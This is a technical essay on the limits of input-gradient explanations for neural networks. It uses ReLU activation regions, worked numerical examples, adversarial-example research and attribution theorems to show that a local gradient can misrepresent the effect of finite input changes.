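# Why an input gradient can mislead about a network's behaviour under finite changes

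## What an input gradient measures and what a finite change asks

The input gradient of a neural network is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the input, giving the rate at which one of the network's outputs changes as that feature changes. The features are pixel values in an image classifier and may be counts of molecular substructures in a drug-screening model. Computing the whole list takes little computation because it requires only a single backward pass through the network. Researchers use the gradient to explain individual decisions, usually interpreting a large entry as a sign that the feature mattered.

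An input gradient measures how fast a network's output changes at one input, in the limit as the change to that input shrinks to zero. A person who wants an explanation nearly always has a change of definite size in mind, such as painting out an object or removing a chemical group. In their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that gradients quantify the effect of infinitesimal changes and are "therefore" an effective way to analyse how modifying features influences the outcome. That inference is exact for a linear function, but for a neural network its accuracy depends on the network, the input and the size of the change.

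### Scores, margins and decision boundaries

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Most networks also apply a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities. The softmax does not change the ranking of the classes, so Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, analyse decisions using the scores before the softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early application of gradient explanations to deep image classifiers, also preferred scores, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

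*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines its "explanation vector" as the gradient of a class probability rather than of a score. For a two-class softmax, this vector points the same way as the gradient of the score difference but is only p(1 − p) times as long, where p is the class probability. That factor shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. With three or more classes, the direction can also differ.

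The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. It is positive while the predicted class leads, and the decision flips when it reaches zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines a boundary for each pair of classes as the set of inputs where their scores are equal, and the distance from an input to that boundary as the size of the smallest displacement that produces a tie. With more than two classes, some of these ties are not on the decision boundary, because a third class may score above both. The paper, like many others, also calls this distance the "margin", but "distance to the boundary" is a safer name because it avoids confusion with the score difference. The score difference takes one subtraction, while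 the exact distance is intractable to compute for a deep network.

### The gradient and the saliency map

Write f for the output of interest. Its input gradient at x is the vector of partial derivatives

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d),

in which each entry is the slope of f along one feature while the others stay fixed. The vector points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its negative in the direction in which f falls fastest. Its length is the slope in that steepest direction.

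A saliency map is a picture of the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry, keep the largest of the three colour-channel values at each pixel, and arrange the results in the shape of the image. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In the paper on robust models, Wang and colleagues instead use "saliency map" for the signed gradient itself.

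### Activation regions

Many of the networks in this literature use ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. A unit is on for network inputs that make its z positive and off for all others. With the set of on units fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is a linear function plus a constant. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the list of on and off units an activation pattern, and the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region.

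Every activation region of a ReLU network is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The gradient is constant within a region, so it exactly predicts the effect of a step that starts and ends in the same region. All of the error in the gradient's predictions comes from steps that cross a border between regions.

A finite change could cross many borders between regions. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. For a network with N units, the count began near N²/2 and changed little during training. By that formula, three layers of twenty units would give about 1,800 regions on a single plane. This is far below the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. Because the count covers an infinite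 plane, it does not show how far any one region extends around a typical input.

Some papers use the term "linear regions" instead, which has several meanings. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives several definitions, including the largest connected sets on which the network computes one linear-plus-constant function, and the largest sets on which it does so, whether or not they are connected. An activation region can be smaller than either, because the network may compute the same function in two neighbouring activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick show that for typical weights most activation regions have distinct gradients, so the distinction rarely matters when interpreting gradients.

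### From a gradient to a finite change

Let δ be a finite change, a vector that says how much to add to each feature. The first-order Taylor expansion of f around x is

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + R(δ).

The first-order prediction of the change in output is the dot product ∇f(x)·δ, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the change in that feature and adds up the results. The linearisation error R(δ) is the actual change minus this prediction. Wherever f is differentiable, R(δ) shrinks faster than the step δ does, so for a short enough step the error is a negligible fraction of the step's length. Taylor's theorem in this form does not determine how short the step must be.

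There is an exact expression for R, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Move from x to x + δ in a straight line, and let t run from 0 to 1 along the way. At fraction t the output is changing at the rate ∇f(x + tδ)·δ. Adding up these rates gives the total change. The first-order prediction amounts to using the starting gradient for the entire journey, so subtracting it leaves

R(δ) = ∫₀¹ [∇f(x + tδ) − ∇f(x)]·δ dt.

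The error is therefore the change in the gradient, accumulated along the step. If the gradient is constant along the step, the error is zero. But the gradient at x alone doesn't show how the gradient changes further along, so we can't tell from it whether the error is zero or large.

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) relies on a matrix form of the same idea. The difference between a network's outputs at two points equals the step between them multiplied by a matrix that depends on both points. This matrix is no larger than the largest Jacobian (the stacked gradients of all the outputs) within a ball that contains the step. The limit on a finite change's effect therefore depends on the Jacobians throughout the ball, and the one at its centre may be much smaller than the largest.

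The Hessian, the d × d matrix of second partial derivatives, is the standard measure of how the gradient changes. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of the gradient changes as feature j changes. For a smooth function and a short step δ, the linearisation error is roughly ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian at x. The Hessian describes the curvature of the score, which differs from the curvature of the decision boundary. For example, the softmax probability of a two-class linear classifier is a curved function with a flat decision boundary.

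In a ReLU network, the Hessian is a poor guide to how the gradient changes. It is zero inside every activation region and undefined on the borders, so at almost every input it shows no curvature, even if the gradient jumps sharply nearby. The integral for R only adds up the gradients along the line, so it still works unless the step runs along a border. For inputs where the gradient is zero, Baehrens and colleagues propose using the Hessian instead. They suggest that at the peak of a smooth hump in the class probability, its leading eigenvector still identifies the influential direction, but not which way along it to go. They concede that this fails where the probability is flat. For the score of a ReLU network, it fails inside every region, because the Hessian is zero there.

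### Three questions about one vector

People use input gradients to try to answer at least three questions. The sensitivity question is how fast the score changes with each feature at this input, which the gradient measures by definition. The edit question is what f(x + δ) would be for a particular chosen change δ, such as setting a patch of pixels to black. The flip question is which change is the smallest that alters the decision, i.e. the δ that minimises ‖δ‖ subject to a margin of zero at x + δ. An answer to the flip question is one kind of counterfactual, a changed version of the input that receives a different decision.

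Published interpretations of the gradient move between local sensitivity and the effect of a finite change. Simonyan and colleagues' second interpretation of their map is that it indicates the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most, which is already a claim about edits. Baehrens and colleagues define their explanation vector purely as a sensitivity, then test it as a guide to editing images. They trained a support vector machine to separate handwritten twos from eights in 16 × 16 images. Because that machine gives no probabilities, they took the gradient from a second classifier fitted to imitate it. They then changed each digit in equal steps along its explanation vector, without recomputing the vector between steps. Some twos turned into eights, and Baehrens and colleagues concluded that the vectors "tell us how to edit our example digits to change the assigned class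 label". Other twos did not turn, and some eights never became twos. The paper's suggested explanation is that those eights lay inside the cloud of eights, far from the boundary. A correct local slope therefore gave a working edit for only some of the digits.

With a linear score none of this can happen. Let f(x) = w·x + b. The gradient is w at every input, so w settles the sensitivity question everywhere. An edit δ changes the score by exactly w·δ. As for the flip, the score has to change by −f(x), and among all steps of a given Euclidean length the ones parallel to w change the score most. The cheapest flip is therefore

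δ* = −f(x) w / ‖w‖², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula and explains it geometrically. The step runs from x to the boundary along a line perpendicular to it, and the vector w is normal to the boundary.

The smallest change that flips a linear classifier's decision is parallel to its weight vector w when size is measured by Euclidean distance. If size is instead the largest amount by which any single feature moves, the smallest flip moves every feature with a non-zero weight by the same amount, and w supplies only the signs. If size is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest flip changes only the feature whose weight is largest in magnitude. In both cases w still determines the direction of the change, but that direction is generally not parallel to w.

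The habit of reading coefficients comes from linear models. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes the common practice of multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. The products add up to the prediction minus the constant term. For a network, the gradient is the obvious substitute for the coefficients. Simonyan and colleagues also begin with a linear score. They note that the argument does not carry over directly to a deep network, because its score is highly non-linear, so they replace the linear model with the score's tangent at the input.

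DeepFool is an algorithm for finding small input changes that flip a network's decision. It takes the step that would flip the decision if the score were linear, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that even this procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest such change.

### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far the three answers can drift apart. It has two features and three ReLU units:

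f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − 4·ReLU(x₂ − 0.2).

The decision is class A if f is positive and class B if it is negative. With the score of B fixed at zero, f is both the score of A and the margin. The input to explain is (0.1, 0).

The units switch on at x₁ = 0, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and these three lines divide the plane into six activation regions. The input lies in the region where 0 < x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ < 0.2. Only the first unit is on there, so the network reduces to f = 1 − x₁. At the input, f = 0.9 and the gradient is (−1, 0).

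Someone who treats the network as linear will conclude from this that the first feature matters, that the second does not, and that the way to lower the score is to raise x₁. They will also expect the decision to flip once x₁ has risen by 0.9, to 1.0.

Raising x₁ lowers the score only until x₁ = 0.5, where f = 0.5. At that point the second unit activates and cancels the first, so f stays at 0.5 for every larger x₁, and no value of x₁ flips the decision while x₂ is 0. Raising x₂ alone can flip it, even though the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero. The score doesn't change until x₂ = 0.2, then falls by 4 for each unit of x₂, and 0.9 − 4(x₂ − 0.2) reaches zero at x₂ = 0.425. This is a simple case of saturation, in which the output hardly responds to a small change in a feature although a large change would matter.

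The smallest flip changes both features. In the region above the input, where x₁ is between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ is above 0.2, the network computes f = 1.8 − x₁ − 4x₂, and its gradient is (−1, −4). The boundary there is the line x₁ + 4x₂ = 1.8. The closest point on that line to the input (0.1, 0) is (0.2, 0.4), so the nearest flip is the step (0.1, 0.4), of length √0.17 ≈ 0.412. The piece of the boundary to the left is at least 0.461 away, and the piece to the right is at least 0.515 away. The downhill gradient direction at the input is (1, 0), about 76 degrees from the direction of the nearest flip.

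| Change to the input (0.1, 0) | First-order prediction | Actual change in f | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ up by 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| x₁ up by 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| x₂ up by 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ up by 0.425 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| x₁ up by 0.1 and x₂ up by 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The two changes that stay inside the starting region have no error. For the others, the errors match the integral for R. For example, when x₁ rises by 0.9, the slope is −1 for the first 0.4 of the step and 0 for the remaining 0.5. The slope therefore exceeds its starting value by 1 over a length of 0.5, which gives an error of +0.5.

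Two of the tools from the linear case fail here as well. Elsayed and colleagues approximate the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the length of its gradient, which here gives 0.9, more than twice the true distance. DeepFool's first step lands on (1.0, 0), where f is still 0.5 and the gradient is (0, 0), so the formula for the next step divides by zero. The gradient at the input is also not normal to any part of the real boundary, whose pieces have normals (−1, −4) and (0, −4). Wang and colleagues, writing on robust models, describe the general problem, in which the closest piece of boundary lies outside the input's activation region and the gradient may be normal only to the extension of some other piece.

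The gradient correctly describes the score's local sensitivity. Near (0.1, 0), the score falls at rate 1 as x₁ increases and does not depend on x₂. The weights were picked to produce the failure, so the example shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are in networks that people train and use.

Three views have support in the literature. The first is that the gradient describes local behaviour accurately, and the mistake is to use it for anything else. The second is that a single gradient gives no information about finite changes unless the curvature of the score is bounded. The third is that gradients are useful only when averaged over many inputs, either in a neighbourhood or along a path, as in integrated gradients. The disagreement is about how far the linear approximation holds in trained networks, whether training a smoother network solves the problem, whether the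 gradient points to the nearest decision boundary, and whether it predicts the effect of a deliberate edit.

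## The case for the gradient as a description of local behaviour

People who defend the plain input gradient usually argue that it measures sensitivity to small input changes, and that the mistake is using it to predict the effects of large edits or flips.

### What the early papers claimed

Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain single decisions, at a time when most methods ranked features for a whole data set. In their experiment with iris flowers, a classifier separated one species, versicolor, from two others, setosa and virginica. The explanation vectors showed that petal length and width were the most important features, but for opposite reasons, since setosa petals are smaller than versicolor petals and virginica petals are larger. A single ranking would not have shown this difference.

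The largest test by Baehrens and colleagues concerned mutagenicity, the tendency of a chemical to cause mutations in DNA. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds, describing each by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures tend to make a compound mutagenic and that five others counteract this. When the researchers ranked all 142 features by average gradient, nine of the ten mutagenic substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth was rare in the data and came 81st. The five protective substructures had a mean rank of 138. The gradients also matched a known exception. Epoxide groups make most compounds mutagenic but not steroids, and the gradient for the epoxide feature was just below zero in steroids containing one.

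This is good evidence that the gradients had the right signs, although most of it comes from averages over thousands of compounds and so is weaker evidence about any single gradient. Baehrens and colleagues also concluded that adding a harmful substructure to a test compound would raise its predicted probability of being mutagenic. That is a claim about a finite change, because adding a substructure raises a count by a whole unit. They inferred it from the gradients and reported no predictions for edited compounds.

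Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score, and tested the resulting saliency maps by using them to locate objects. They took the pixels with the top 5% of saliency values as a sample of the object and the lowest 30% as background, used colour to extend the object to similar pixels nearby, and drew a box around the result. This gave an error rate of 46.4% on the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winning entry had 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, not object locations. The result shows that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but not what would happen to the score if someone painted the object out, and they did not claim that it did.

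### Exact in the limit, with no baseline

The main argument for the gradient is that it is exact in the limit of small changes, because it is a derivative. Methods that fit a simpler model to the network's outputs around an input do not have this guarantee.

The gradient also needs no baseline. Many other attribution methods compare the input with a reference, such as a black image or an average over the training data, and their results depend on which reference the user picks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the gradient is the same whatever the baseline. This is an advantage for the sensitivity question, which involves no comparison with another input. It is less of an advantage when the user wants to compare the input with a specific alternative, such as the same X-ray without a watermark, because the gradient does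 not take that second input into account.

A ranking of features by gradient depends on the choice of units. Converting a length from metres to centimetres shrinks its gradient entry by a factor of 100, although the model behaves as before. Baehrens and colleagues rescaled their features by the mean and variance of the training set, so their rankings compare slopes per standard deviation. The pixels of an image already share a scale, so their gradients can be compared without this step.

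Another objection is that even an exact coefficient can credit the wrong variable. Suppose that x₁ is a signal plus interference and x₂ measures only the interference. The best linear model of the signal is x₁ − x₂, which gives x₂ a weight of −1, even though x₂ alone is not associated with the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradient methods for giving importance to such variables, and criticises Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations on the same grounds. Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. The model does use x₂, and its output would change if x₂ changed. Baehrens and colleagues said explicitly that they were explaining the classifier's label, whether or not it was right. Such an explanation is not enough for a chemist who wants to learn which chemical groups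 cause mutations.

### The coefficients of the active linear piece

The argument is stronger for ReLU networks, because the gradient is exact over a whole activation region. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove that such a network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each applying inside one convex region of the input space, and give the classifiers' coefficients in closed form.

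The derivation works layer by layer. At a given input, one can replace the ReLU units of a layer with a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A network with weight matrices W₁, W₂, …, W_L then has the scores

W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁ x + constant.

Each row of this matrix product is the gradient of one class's score. In the two-input network from the previous section, the output weights are (−1, 1, −4), and only the first unit is on at (0.1, 0). The product at that point is (−1, 0), which matches the gradient found in that section.

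Chu and colleagues also write down the linear inequalities that define each region. These give the range over which the coefficients hold, which a gradient alone does not provide. In the example, the inequalities are 0 < x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ < 0.2.

They also describe the coefficients as the features that define the network's decision boundary, but this doesn't follow from exactness. The linear classifier for the example's region is 1 − x₁. Its boundary, at x₁ = 1, lies outside the region and doesn't match any of the network's boundaries.

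The argument from linear pieces also depends on the type of network. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) examined several families of language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. These models have no regions of exact linearity because they use smooth activation functions, normalisation layers and attention. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying the Jacobian by the input reproduces the output, but Golden found that this does not hold for the ordinary Jacobian of a language model. He obtained a near-exact match, with a relative error of about one in a million, by using a "detached" Jacobian, which is computed by freezing the non-linear terms at their current values before differentiating.

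The detached Jacobian differs from the gradient, as the Swish activation function shows. Swish(x) is x multiplied by the sigmoid of x. At x = 1 its value is 0.731 and its true slope is 0.928. Freezing the sigmoid gives a coefficient of 0.731, which reproduces the output at x = 1 but underestimates the effect of even a tiny change in x. Golden notes that his reconstruction holds only at the input where he computed it. For these models the ordinary gradient is still exact in the limit of small changes, but it does not stay exact over any region around the input.

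### Single-step adversarial perturbations

The early evidence that the gradient can be useful for changes people would make came from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks misclassify these inputs because they behave too much like linear functions, and not because they are extremely non-linear, as many researchers had suspected.

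Their argument starts from a linear score w·x with n features, each of which an attacker may change by at most ε. The score rises most if every feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the average size of a weight is m, the total rise is εmn, which grows with the number of features even when ε is fixed. For a 784-pixel image and ε = 0.25, the rise is 196 times the average weight size. If the weights all had the same size and each feature moved by ε in a random direction, the typical change would be only 7 times that size.

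To attack a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the gradient of the training loss and took one step:

x + ε · sign(∇J(x)).

For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss, ∇J is the sum of the margin gradients for all the rival classes, reversed in sign and weighted by each rival's probability. The step therefore tends to reduce the margins, mainly those against the most probable rivals. For logistic regression, which is linear before its final sigmoid, the step is exactly the most damaging change of its size. It raised a logistic regression model's error rate in distinguishing threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

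Using the gradient to alter images also caused networks to misclassify them. On MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, a maxout network (a type of piecewise linear network) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such networks misclassified less than 1% of ordinary test images. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 0.1. People can still read the altered digits, so finite changes of this size matter in practice, and the gradient at the original image was enough to find them. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted".

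A high success rate is weaker evidence for the first-order prediction than it looks, though. An attack succeeds whenever the margin falls below zero, even if the margin falls by a tenth of the predicted amount or by ten times that amount. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the class scores along the step for one image of a four and found them "conspicuously piecewise linear". But a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, and the accuracy of the first-order prediction depends on how much the slope changes from one piece to the next.

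Results on larger images suggest that the gradient changes a good deal along the step. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the single-step attack on ImageNet gave error rates of about 63–69% for step sizes from 2 to 32. If the margins kept falling at their initial rate, a step sixteen times as long would reduce them by sixteen times as much, and the error rate should climb well above this range.

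*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation more directly. It reports that an image and its single-step adversarial version lie in different linear regions, and that the network is more non-linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result rules out the strict version, in which the whole step stays in one linear region. A looser version could still hold, because a step that crosses many borders can end near the predicted score if the slope changes little at each border or if the changes cancel out.

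The attack also gives little support to saliency maps. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel with a non-zero entry by the same amount, whereas an unsigned saliency map keeps only the sizes. A network could be easy to attack in this way even if the sizes were useless for identifying which pixels matter.

### A guarantee for small enough changes

Bilodeau and colleagues formalise the local view in their Proposition 3.5. The task is to tell from the gradient alone whether a model is sensitive to feature j near an input x. For a chosen radius r and sensitivity level s, the model counts as insensitive to the feature if moving it by up to r in either direction never changes the output by more than rs/2, and as sensitive if some such move changes the output by more than rs. Cases in between count as neither, so neither answer is treated as an error.

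The proposition covers any class of models that have a gradient at x. It states that for every s there is a radius r at which some test that uses only the gradient gives the right answer for every sensitive and every insensitive model in the class.

The test in the appendix amounts to checking whether the slope |∂f/∂x_j| is greater than 3s/4. It works whenever the linearisation error is at most rs/4 for all moves up to r. If the feature is sensitive, some move changes the output by more than rs, so the first-order prediction for that move is greater than 3rs/4 and the slope is greater than 3s/4. If the feature is insensitive, a move of length r changes the output by at most rs/2, so the first-order prediction is at most 3rs/4 and the slope is at most 3s/4.

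The proof chooses r and the model in the wrong order. The proposition fixes r first and then requires the test to work for every model in the class, but the proof starts with a single model and gets r from that model's differentiability. Another model may need a smaller r, and if the class is infinite, there may be no r small enough for all of them.

A counterexample is easy to build. For any r, compare the function that is zero everywhere with

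f(x′) = 2s(x′_j − x_j)² / r.

Both functions have a gradient of zero at x. The zero function is insensitive to feature j, but f is sensitive to it because f changes by 2rs at distance r. A test that uses only the gradient gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. The single ReLU unit 4s·ReLU(x′_j − x_j − r/2) could replace f in this argument, since it is flat around x and also reaches 2rs at distance r. The proposition as worded is therefore false for the class of all functions differentiable at x and for the class of all ReLU networks differentiable there.

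The proof does work if one bound on the linearisation error covers the whole class:

|f(x + αe_j) − f(x) − α ∂f/∂x_j(x)| ≤ rs/4 for every f in the class and every |α| ≤ r,

where e_j is a unit step in feature j. Several kinds of class meet this condition:

- Any finite set of models meets it for a small enough r, since one can take the smallest of their individual radii.
- If the second derivative along feature j never exceeds M in size for any model in the class, any r up to s/(2M) will do.
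- ReLU networks meet it if the activation region around x extends at least r in both directions along feature j, because the error there is zero.

A limit on the slope alone isn't enough. If the models may have slopes up to some L greater than s, a ReLU unit that switches on just beyond x can have zero gradient at x and still change the output by more than rs within radius r.

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this result with their proof that methods such as integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at the same task. But that proof covers a class of models that includes every piecewise linear function with a gradient at x, and the ReLU counterexample shows that the gradient does no better on such a class. The contrast holds for a narrower class, such as models that are linear within the radius and unrestricted beyond it. On that class the gradient test is always right, while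 a method that uses a distant baseline still depends on the model's behaviour far from x.

The two-input network shows both outcomes. Take s = 0.5, which makes the test's threshold 0.375. At the input (0.1, 0), the slope has size 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With r = 0.1, the test correctly classifies x₁ as sensitive and x₂ as insensitive. With r = 0.3, raising x₂ by 0.3 lowers the score by 0.4, well above the rs = 0.15 that makes a feature sensitive. The slope for x₂ is still 0, so the test wrongly classifies x₂ as insensitive.

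### What the view concedes

Defenders of the gradient concede most of this. Bilodeau and colleagues call the failures of local methods "well understood". Their example is someone who wants to know how to change a model's decision when the necessary change lies outside the neighbourhood the method covers. They also say that the gradient can clearly fail even on simple tasks that involve a "moderately local region".

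Baehrens and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they explained a support vector machine through a second classifier that imitated it. The closest imitation gave explanation vectors of zero in the interior of each class, which was accurate because the machine's decision doesn't change there. They suggested that a smoother imitation, though it matched the machine less closely, might be more useful in practice because its vectors pointed towards the other class. When they smoothed too much, some vectors pointed the wrong way.

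For questions about changes of a specific size, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. This works if the model's slope is limited, because any noticeable change in the output then extends over a region of inputs large enough for sampling to find. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change to ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose slope is at most 1. About 20,000 evaluations would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, whereas computing the gradient takes one backward pass.

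## The case that one gradient tells nothing about finite changes unless curvature is bounded

Sceptics argue that a gradient alone supports no claim about a finite change, however small, because the slope may be different just beyond the input. Such a claim also requires a bound on the score's curvature, which limits how fast the gradient can change.

### Saturation

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) repeats the usual example of saturation from earlier work, a network with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the first-order estimate of the change in output is zero for every step. Someone who reads the gradient as a measure of importance will conclude that the network's only feature doesn't matter, even though moving x from 2 to 0 lowers the output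 from 1 to 0.

A small but nonzero gradient can also mislead. Let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the probability that a two-class classifier gives to its predicted class, where z is the log-odds, the difference between the two scores. At z = 8, the probability is 0.99966 and its slope, p(1 − p), is about 0.000335. Multiplying this slope by a step of −8 in z gives a predicted fall of 0.0027. The probability actually falls by about 0.5, to 0.5, which is some 186 times the predicted fall.

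Taking the gradient of the margin z removes the error in the sigmoid case. It doesn't help in the ReLU example, because the score itself is flat.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in Inception, a trained 22-layer image classifier. They multiplied all the pixel values in thirty random ImageNet photographs by a factor α, from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), and plotted the probability of the predicted class against α. Every curve flattened as α rose, and most had flattened by α = 0.2. Some curves flattened at probabilities well below 1, and the scores before the softmax flattened too, so the softmax cannot be the whole cause.

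Sundararajan and colleagues used a photograph of a reflex camera, which the network classified correctly with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. Ranking the pixels by their slopes at the original image, where all the slopes were tiny, did not predict the effect of a large edit.

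The scaling test follows only one direction through the space of images. A flat curve in that direction shows that the dot product ∇f(x)·x is close to zero, which can happen even with large gradient entries if they cancel out. For the camera photograph, though, the researchers also plotted the average size of the gradient entries, and it was nearly zero at full brightness.

Well-trained networks can saturate even though vanishing gradients hinder training. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that the gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well, when the input is far from the decision boundary. If they are right, the gradient is least useful for explaining a network's most confident decisions, and further training won't help.

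### A small bump can produce any gradient

The opposite failure is a large gradient for a feature that has almost no effect. It is easy to build one into the two-input network from the first section, whose score at (0.1, 0) is 0.9 and whose gradient there is (−1, 0). Let t = x₁ − 0.1 and r = 0.00003, and add four more ReLU units:

b(t) = −100·ReLU(t + 2r) + 200·ReLU(t + r) − 200·ReLU(t − r) + 100·ReLU(t − 2r).

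This function is zero up to t = −2r, falls to −0.003 at t = −r, rises with a slope of 100 to +0.003 at t = r, and returns to zero at t = 2r, where it stays. Adding b makes the network's gradient at (0.1, 0) equal to (99, 0). It changes the network's score by at most 0.003, and only where x₁ is within 0.00006 of 0.1.

For a rise of 0.3 in x₁, the first-order prediction is now +29.7, while the actual change is still −0.3. The other changes tested in the first section have the same effects as before, and the nearest flip is still the step (0.1, 0.4). The new gradient is a correct derivative, but it gives the wrong sign for the effect of any change to x₁ that a person would think of making.

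The same trick works for any function f at any input x. To obtain a gradient v, set w = v − ∇f(x) and add

b(x′) = w·(x′ − x) · (1 − |x′ − x|²/r²)²

at points x′ within a distance r of x, and nothing elsewhere. This bump is differentiable and equals zero at x, where its gradient is w. Its largest value is about 0.286|w|r, so with r = 3ε/|w| it changes the function by less than ε everywhere.

Such a bump requires high curvature. Suppose b starts from zero with slope |w| and its slope can change by at most β per unit of distance. Then b keeps rising for a distance of at least |w|/β and gains at least |w|²/(2β). Keeping b below ε therefore requires β ≥ |w|²/(2ε), which is about 1.7 million for a slope of 100 and ε = 0.003. A curvature bound below this figure would rule out the bump, but a bound on the size of the disturbance would not, because one can always make the bump smaller and narrower.

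### Measuring whether an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this reasoning into theorems. They imagine a user who knows only that the function f belongs to some class, such as the linear functions. When the user sees the output f(x) at one input x, the remaining candidates are the functions in the class with that output at x. Seeing the gradient at x narrows these to the functions that also have that gradient there. How informative the gradient is depends on how much simpler this smaller set is.

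A gradient can rule out some functions and still be uninformative about finite changes. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with decision trees of depth three, whose outputs are constant except for jumps at the cuts. Every such tree has a zero gradient at almost every input. A user who sees a zero gradient at an input x can therefore rule out only the trees with a cut passing exactly through x. For any of these trees and any finite list of other inputs, moving the cut slightly to one side gives a tree that has the same outputs on the list and is not ruled out. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation "non-trivial" but not "informative".

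To measure simplicity the paper uses Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory that measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs z₁, …, zₙ at random and flip a fair coin for each to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average, over many such draws, of the best agreement:

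Rₙ = average of max_f (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ).

If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because a fixed function has no correlation, on average, with labels chosen by coin flips. An explanation is informative if it strictly reduces the complexity of the candidate set.

As a small example of the definition, suppose there is one feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the user knows that the output at x = 0 is 0. Let n = 1, so each draw has one random input z and one label.

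- If f is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, the best candidate has slope +1 or −1 and reaches an agreement of |z|, which averages 0.5. Once the user sees the gradient, a single line is left and the complexity drops to 0.
- If f can be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, some candidate matches the label exactly, so the complexity is 1. After the user sees the gradient it is still 1, because a candidate can have the required slope at 0 and then bend towards the label before it gets to z.

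### Linear, nearly linear and arbitrary functions

Proposition 2 of the paper states that, for linear functions with bounded coefficients, gradients are informative at every interior input. The output and gradient at one point determine the whole function.

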